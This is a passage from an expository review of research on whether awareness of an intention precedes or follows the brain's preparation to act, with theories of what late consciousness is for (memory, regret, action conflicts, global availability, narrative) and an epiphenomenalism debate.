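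On this view, the order of events in Libet's experiment is unsurprising, because information has to be available before anyone can base a report on it. The proposal fits the 2025 experiment if people rely mainly on the last part of the signal, which was strong only when they could no longer stop. It fits less well with the idea that people report an intention as soon as the potential begins.

Awareness of having acted may depend on other signals. In *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action*, people played a sliding-block game and were unaware of some of their moves. A negative wave resembling the late readiness potential, but further back on the head, began about 600 milliseconds before the moves. Its size did not differ significantly between moves people were aware of and moves they were not, but an earlier positive wave was larger before moves they were unaware of. The result is another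 reason not to treat this kind of negative wave as a marker of awareness, although being aware of a past move is different from intending the next one.

Jeay-Bizot's doctoral dissertation, *From intention to action* (2026), examines whether early brain signals show that the brain has already decided. In one comparison, software could distinguish key presses from automatic picture changes only shortly before the press. The dissertation also explains why some earlier studies seemed to predict movements sooner. Those studies trained software to distinguish the EEG before a movement from an earlier stretch of the same recording. A slowly changing signal will usually differ from its value two seconds earlier, whether or not a movement is coming, so software can learn this difference and appear to have found an early decision.

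Another study in the dissertation shows that the choice of reference voltage can change the size of an early signal and when it seems to begin. In a third study, when people's decisions felt spontaneous, the early signals did not indicate which option they would choose. Jeay-Bizot also tested a new way of timing intentions, by measuring how easily suggestion influences people's reports of an intention. This method placed the start of the intention closer to the start of the brain signals.

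Jeay-Bizot concludes that researchers have not yet shown that decisions are present in brain data before people are aware of them. This does not establish that awareness comes first, because EEG could miss an early decision. But anyone who claims that the decision comes first needs to find a signal that indicates what the person will do, and to show that it occurs before she is aware of her choice.

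### What an earlier intention would change

In Braun and colleagues' analysis, brain activity began an average of 698 milliseconds before muscle activity. If people become aware of an intention 1,420 milliseconds before moving, awareness would come about 720 milliseconds before that average onset. Even if judging one's own preparation takes 300 milliseconds, awareness would still come first by about 420 milliseconds. This would remove the basis for saying that awareness generally follows the start of the brain's preparation. The order would not reverse in every case, because some readiness potentials start up to two seconds before a movement.

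It would also remove the time pressure on the veto. With the limit of 130 milliseconds for a tone, people would have almost 1.3 seconds to change their minds, compared with a tenth of a second or less in the calculations based on Libet's clock.

These consequences follow only if people are aware of the intention before anyone asks. If the tone makes them aware of it, without a tone they might notice it as late as Libet's students did, or not at all. In that case, a driver who could have said, if asked, that she was about to change lanes could start to check her plan only when something drew her attention to it, such as a passenger's question or a car in the mirror. If the answer depends on brain activity after the tone, a yes does not establish that the person had an intention when the tone sounded.

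The claim that awareness follows the decision also depends on when the brain decides. If the brain decides only when a noisy signal reaches a threshold, awareness that began even modestly earlier would precede the decision. Consciousness could then still prevent mistakes, but it would do so by changing a plan before the brain committed to it. To correct a decision already made, it would have to act during the movement or afterwards.

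## Recent theories of what late awareness is for, 2015 to 2026

Awareness that comes too late to start or stop one act may still affect the next. Some researchers have proposed that people use this awareness to remember what they did, regret it or explain it to others. Others think that consciousness has its effect before an act, and still others think it has no effect.

### A memory of decisions already made

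Budson, Richman and Kensinger (2022) propose in *Consciousness as a Memory System* that consciousness evolved as part of episodic memory, which is memory for particular events in one's own life. Episodic memory lets people recombine parts of past events to imagine what might happen next, though it is a poor record of the past because people forget a great deal and misremember much of the rest. Budson and colleagues propose that people only later came to use consciousness for solving problems, abstract reasoning and language.

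In one of their examples, someone remembers finding berries near a cave every autumn, and also remembers a bear chasing her there. By combining the two memories, she can foresee another chase. She can then compare that future with one in which the bear doesn't chase her, and look for ways to bring about the second, such as checking whether the bear is in its lair.

If consciousness serves memory, it can lag behind events. On this theory, the brain perceives, decides and acts unconsciously, and the person then experiences a memory of doing so. The memory includes the time of the event, so people don't notice the delay, which Budson and colleagues estimate at about half a second.

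They apply this even to carefully considered decisions. They compare unconscious processes to a horse and the conscious mind to its rider, who sees the world on a screen that runs half a second late. The rider can call up memories, imagine where each path leads and urge the horse towards one of them. But the horse chooses, and the rider then remembers the choice as her own. Consciousness therefore supplies information before a slow decision and records the decision afterwards. Because the information comes while the choice is still open, it does not correct a decision already made.

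### When later events change what people see

Much of the evidence comes from postdictive effects in perception. In a 2013 experiment that Budson and colleagues describe, people who saw a red disc for 40 milliseconds reported a red disc. When a green disc followed in the same place for another 40 milliseconds, they saw a single yellow disc. The two displays were identical for the first 40 milliseconds, so if people had become conscious of red during that time, they should have seen red first in both cases. Budson and colleagues propose that the two colours blend in sensory memory, and the person then remembers yellow.

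This experiment shows only that the experience of a colour takes more than 40 milliseconds to settle, but other experiments have found longer intervals. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex could change how people saw flashed stimuli up to 370 milliseconds after they appeared. In 2019, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog showed people a stream of images, each of two vertical bars, one above the other. In the first image the bars were slightly out of line, and people could report the direction of the offset about 75 per cent of the time. If an image up to 450 milliseconds later had the opposite offset, the two offsets cancelled out and people could only guess.

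When someone is tapped five times at the wrist, three times near the elbow and twice near the shoulder, the taps seem to hop up the arm. Effects like this have two possible explanations. The brain may delay the experience until the later taps have arrived, or the person may briefly feel the early taps at the wrist before the brain overwrites the memory. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that nothing could distinguish the two accounts.

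In 1995, Cowan and Greenspahn tried to test whether people see apparent movement all at once or see the object arrive before the brain fills in the movement. A target appeared on the left of a screen and, 100 milliseconds later, on the right, so that it seemed to move across. People responded as quickly as they could, either when the target passed the midpoint or when it reached the end. If they had seen it arrive first, they should have responded sooner to the end. They were equally fast, which suggests that the whole movement became conscious at once. But if unconscious processes trigger the response, as Budson and colleagues believe, its timing may not show when the experience began.

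### From late perception to late decisions

Some decisions are too fast for conscious perception to guide them. A professional baseball player has to decide whether to swing within about 125 milliseconds of the ball leaving the pitcher's hand, and the ball arrives after 300 to 400. If awareness took half a second, the ball would have passed before the batter was conscious of the throw. But the people in Maoz and colleagues' experiment took an average of 2.33 seconds to choose between two charities. With the same delay, they would have been conscious of the names for

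2.33 − 0.5 = 1.83 seconds

before they pressed the key. So even if perception is late, awareness of the options can come well before a decision.

Budson and colleagues' theory implies that the choice of a charity would still be unconscious, however long people thought about it. Postdictive effects in perception can't show this, because the time it takes to see a disc may have little to do with the time it takes to become aware of a choice. Bear and Bloom's experiment involved choices, but the effect appeared only when people were hurried. Budson and colleagues also cite Libet's results on the readiness potential, but they accept that Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene may have explained that signal correctly, in which case it does not mark an unconscious decision.

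Another of their examples is an experiment that W. Grey Walter performed in 1963 and Dennett later described in a book. Patients with electrodes in the motor cortex believed they were advancing a slide projector by pressing a button, but the button was a dummy and signals from the electrodes advanced the slides. The patients said the slide changed just as they were about to press, but before they had decided to. Budson and colleagues conclude that the patients had decided unconsciously and became aware of the decision only after the slide began to change.

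A simpler explanation is that the patients expected a short delay between starting to press and seeing the next slide, and the electrodes removed it, which might have been enough to surprise them. People who feel they are about to press a button also have some awareness of what they are going to do, much like people who answer yes to a probe.

### Learning from mistakes without a memory of them

Amnesia provides better evidence that conscious memory helps people correct themselves. Budson and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which people with impaired episodic memory had difficulty learning from their errors, although their implicit memory, which works without conscious recall, was nearly normal. But Budson and colleagues also accept that people with damage to the hippocampus, which disrupts episodic memory, seem to be conscious in the ordinary sense. A patient could therefore notice a mistake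 and still repeat it because she has no lasting record of it. This shows that the record matters, but not that it has to be conscious.

Some experiments suggest that people can briefly retain information about a stimulus without having been aware of it. In 2017, Trübutschek and colleagues asked people where a stimulus had appeared a short time earlier. People answered better than chance even when they said they had not seen it, and brain recordings indicated that they used a different mechanism from the one for stimuli they had seen. In a 2021 study, strongly masked stimuli sped up some people's later responses but did not make them more accurate.

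Budson and colleagues reply that the 2017 result should not count as working memory. They suggest that the masked stimuli in the 2021 study may have been partly conscious, or too weak to form a true episodic memory. These replies could be right, but if any memory without awareness counts as a different kind of memory, the theory becomes true by definition, and no experiment could show that explicit memory works unconsciously. Budson and colleagues also propose tests that could count against their theory, such as checking whether drugs that impair explicit memory also impair awareness.

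### Regret and answering to other people

In *What's the Use of Consciousness?*, Frith and Metzinger (2016) look for the benefit of consciousness in how people live together. They doubt that people need it to control most of their actions. They describe an experiment in which people walking on a treadmill were told to change their pace in a certain way when the treadmill's responsiveness changed. The walkers did so correctly for about six seconds before they reported noticing the change.

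People are vividly aware of controlling what they do. Frith and Metzinger divide this experience into the sense of doing something and the belief that one could have done something else. Regret requires both. Suppose someone repeats a friend's secret and loses the friendship. She knows she caused the loss and could and should have kept quiet. She feels this as a plain fact about herself, so she can't easily dismiss it, and her group's rule about secrets becomes part of how she sees herself. The next time she hears a secret, the prospect of feeling that regret again may stop her from repeating it. Because she regards the act as her own, she can also explain it to her friend and accept the blame.

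*Action, agency and responsibility* (Frith, 2013) traces the sense of responsibility to the link people perceive between an action and its outcome, and to their thoughts about what else they could have done. The experiments on key presses and tones support the first part, because the press and the tone seem closer together in time only when the press is deliberate, and further apart when a magnetic pulse moves the finger.

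Regret fits the idea of a correcting layer well, because it comes after the act, compares the outcome with what another choice would have brought, and can change later choices. Frith argues that the experience of agency is more than an epiphenomenon, because people may choose differently when they anticipate regret. But the comparison alone might change the choice, and the unpleasant feeling might merely accompany the comparison. Frith and Metzinger can't rule this out, because they assume from the start that conscious experience has effects.

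People can also regret the wrong thing. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers persuaded participants to justify a decision they had not made. Someone who can defend a choice she never made could presumably also regret it, and then change something that was not at fault. Her account may still help her get on with other people, who rarely know the real cause either. Frith regards agency, regret and responsibility as cultural phenomena unique to humans, so the theory doesn't explain what consciousness does for other animals.

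### Competing demands on the muscles

Morsella and colleagues proposed passive frame theory in 2015, according to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*. In this theory, consciousness matters before an action. They call everything a person is conscious of at one moment the conscious field. The brain keeps updating this field, and what the muscles do next depends on it.

The theory starts from the fact that different brain systems control the same muscles, which *Adaptive Skeletal Muscle Action Requires Anticipation and “Conscious Broadcasting”* compares to a shared steering wheel. A swimmer underwater feels an urge to breathe and an inclination to hold her breath, but she can't do both. *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* explains that such conflicts between actions have to enter consciousness, while conflicts within perception do not. For example, when a voice and the speaker's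 lips give different syllables, the brain can combine them without the listener being aware of a conflict.

Consciousness presents the swimmer's two inclinations together but does not settle the conflict between them. Unconscious systems respond to both. *The reflexive imagery task* describes this as one-way communication, in which action systems sample conscious contents but those contents have no access to one another. In the task, people look at a picture and try not to say its name in their heads, but the name often comes to mind anyway. This suggests that unconscious processes produce conscious contents whether or not the person wants them.

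In passive frame theory, awareness of the conflicting urges comes before the brain commits to an action, so it doesn't correct a decision already made. Unconscious systems do any comparing, and the theory's main claim about awareness is that these systems need it to resolve conflicts between actions.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* questions this claim because the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, can release one action and inhibit its competitors without conscious access. The paper also calls the evidence for the theory "primarily taxonomic", meaning that it sorts conflicts by whether people are aware of them but doesn't show what the awareness contributes. Van Gaal and colleagues' experiments with masked stop signals are a more direct problem for the theory. Pressing a key and holding back are competing demands on the same hand, yet a signal that people did not notice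 sometimes stopped them from pressing. Supporters could answer that people were at least aware of trying to respond, so one side of the conflict was conscious.

### Making information available and monitoring it

In 2017, Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider separated two functions that are both called "consciousness" and are easily confused. Dehaene summarises them in Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*. The first, C1, is global availability, in which the brain selects information, amplifies it and shares it widely, so that a person can talk about it or use it in new ways. The second, C2, is self-representation, in which a system has information about itself. A person with both functions can know what she knows and what she doesn't. C0 is processing that needs neither function.

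When a driver reads a road sign and can use the information to plan her route, that is C1. Registering that she may have misread the sign is C2. She needs both to act flexibly on her doubt, for example by asking a passenger, because the doubt itself must become available for speech and planning.

Students showed an error-related negativity after eye movements they did not know were wrong, which suggests that monitoring can occur without global availability. People can also be conscious of a sunset without checking anything. Correcting errors may therefore be one of several uses of consciousness. This view avoids Gray's difficulty in explaining why people are conscious of so much that is going well.

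In Dehaene's theory, information becomes available through ignition, a sudden burst of activity that links distant brain areas. The evidence for this is mixed. Supporters treat a brain wave about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus as a sign of ignition. *Three propositions about conscious experience and their implications for theories of consciousness* (White, 2026) reviews studies in which the wave did not appear when people saw a stimulus but had no task to perform on it. The wave may therefore reflect preparing a report rather than becoming conscious.

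### An account of ourselves that others can use

Oakley and Halligan (2017), in *Chasing the Rainbow*, also think that the brain broadcasts selected information internally, but deny that consciousness controls any part of this process. They argue that non-conscious systems turn some of their outputs into a continuous personal narrative, which the brain stores in autobiographical memory. They compare the conscious experience that accompanies this narrative to the rainbow that accompanies sunlight passing through raindrops, which is real but has no influence on the weather.

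The narrative is useful because people can share it. If a woman tells her neighbours that she ate some mushrooms from the wood and became ill, they can avoid those mushrooms. Sharing narratives also helps people predict one another's behaviour and pass on what they know. Oakley and Halligan attribute the evolutionary advantage to this communication, not to the experience that accompanies the narrative.

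They point to hypnosis experiments in which people made movements without experiencing any intention to make them, yet a readiness potential still preceded the movements. They conclude that people experience an intention only if the brain's preparation becomes part of the narrative. The experiments suggest that the brain can prepare a movement without a conscious intention, but they don't show that conscious intentions contribute nothing when people have them.

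In *The How and Why of Consciousness?*, Meese (2018) objected that consciousness must affect what people say, because they can talk about it. Epiphenomenalists reply that the experience and the words share a cause, as they also say about pain. Meese also pointed out that the theory would work just as well without consciousness, since a machine could store some of its internal operations as a personal narrative. *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* later restated the theory and made clear that it is not meant to explain how the brain produces experience.

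Oakley and Halligan's theory is hard to distinguish from Budson and colleagues' by looking at behaviour. In both, unconscious processes make the decision, and people later use a record of what happened. Budson and colleagues think experience is an essential part of that record, while Oakley and Halligan think experience merely accompanies it.

### Conscious information and its being conscious

The theories meet the four conditions for an error-correcting layer to different degrees:

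| Theory | Awareness follows the commitment | Comparison | Action that changes | Change needs awareness itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budson and colleagues | Yes, though conscious memories can inform the decision | Between possible futures | A later one | Yes, if experience is inseparable from the memory process |
| Frith and Metzinger | Yes, for regret | Between the outcome and what could have happened | A later one | Assumed |
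| Passive frame theory | No | Only in unconscious systems | The coming one | Claimed for conflicts between actions |
| Dehaene, Lau and Kouider | Not necessarily | Part of self-monitoring | This one or a later one | Yes, if the change needs global availability |
| Oakley and Halligan | Yes | Only in unconscious systems | A later one, including other people's | No |

White objects to any theory that claims to meet the last condition. Seeing red differs from seeing blue, but a person is conscious in both cases, so being conscious must be something other than the particular information. White argues that any effect information has depends on its content and its location in the brain, not on whether it is conscious.

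People may correct the errors they notice because information about those errors has reached a part of the brain from which it can influence planning, rather than because they are conscious of the errors. Similarly, if all the notes on an office noticeboard are yellow and the white ones are in drawers, the staff may act only on yellow notes because those are the ones they can read, not because of their color. White makes this point about memory in particular. People may remember conscious events better because the information is somewhere the brain can store it from, which would also explain much of Budson and colleagues' evidence.

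White also holds that information can be conscious but the processes that work on it cannot. People know what sentence they have just spoken, but not how they coordinated their lips and tongue. In this account, the felt wish to move is a copy of the command that the brain is about to send to the muscles. An unconscious comparator checks the copy against the plan and, if they match, releases the movement. Error correction is therefore unconscious, and the person is aware only of the copy. The account requires people to feel the wish about 200 milliseconds before they move, but reported times vary too widely to support such a precise sequence.

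White concludes that a system exactly like the human brain, but without conscious information, would work in exactly the same way. The best reply builds on a comparison that Budson and colleagues make with heat. In a simple gas, the average energy of the molecules' motion and the temperature are related by

½mv² = (3/2)kT,

where m is the mass of a molecule, v² the average of its squared speed, k a constant and T the temperature. If a heated balloon bursts, a physicist can explain this by describing how the molecules strike the rubber, without using the word "heat". But the heat still helped to burst the balloon, because it consists in the motion of the molecules.

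If consciousness is a certain brain process, a full description of that process also describes consciousness, even if the word never appears. A system without consciousness would then lack the process, so it could not be exactly like a brain. Frith and Metzinger also reject the possibility of zombies, imagined beings that behave exactly like humans but experience nothing.

Someone can pin a white note to the noticeboard and see whether the staff act on it, but as Shapiro and Sober argued, nobody can run that kind of test on experience.

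White could answer that the comparison with heat assumes the point in dispute. Physicists can explain why faster molecules make a gas hotter, but no one can explain why any brain process should feel like something, as Budson and colleagues admit. The reply therefore doesn't establish that experience has any effect. But White's conclusion doesn't follow either, because leaving the word "conscious" out of a model of the brain doesn't show that the brain could do the same things without consciousness. Experiments can identify corrections that people make only when the relevant information is conscious. We can credit the experience itself with those corrections only if we also accept that it is identical with the brain process behind them or has effects of its own.
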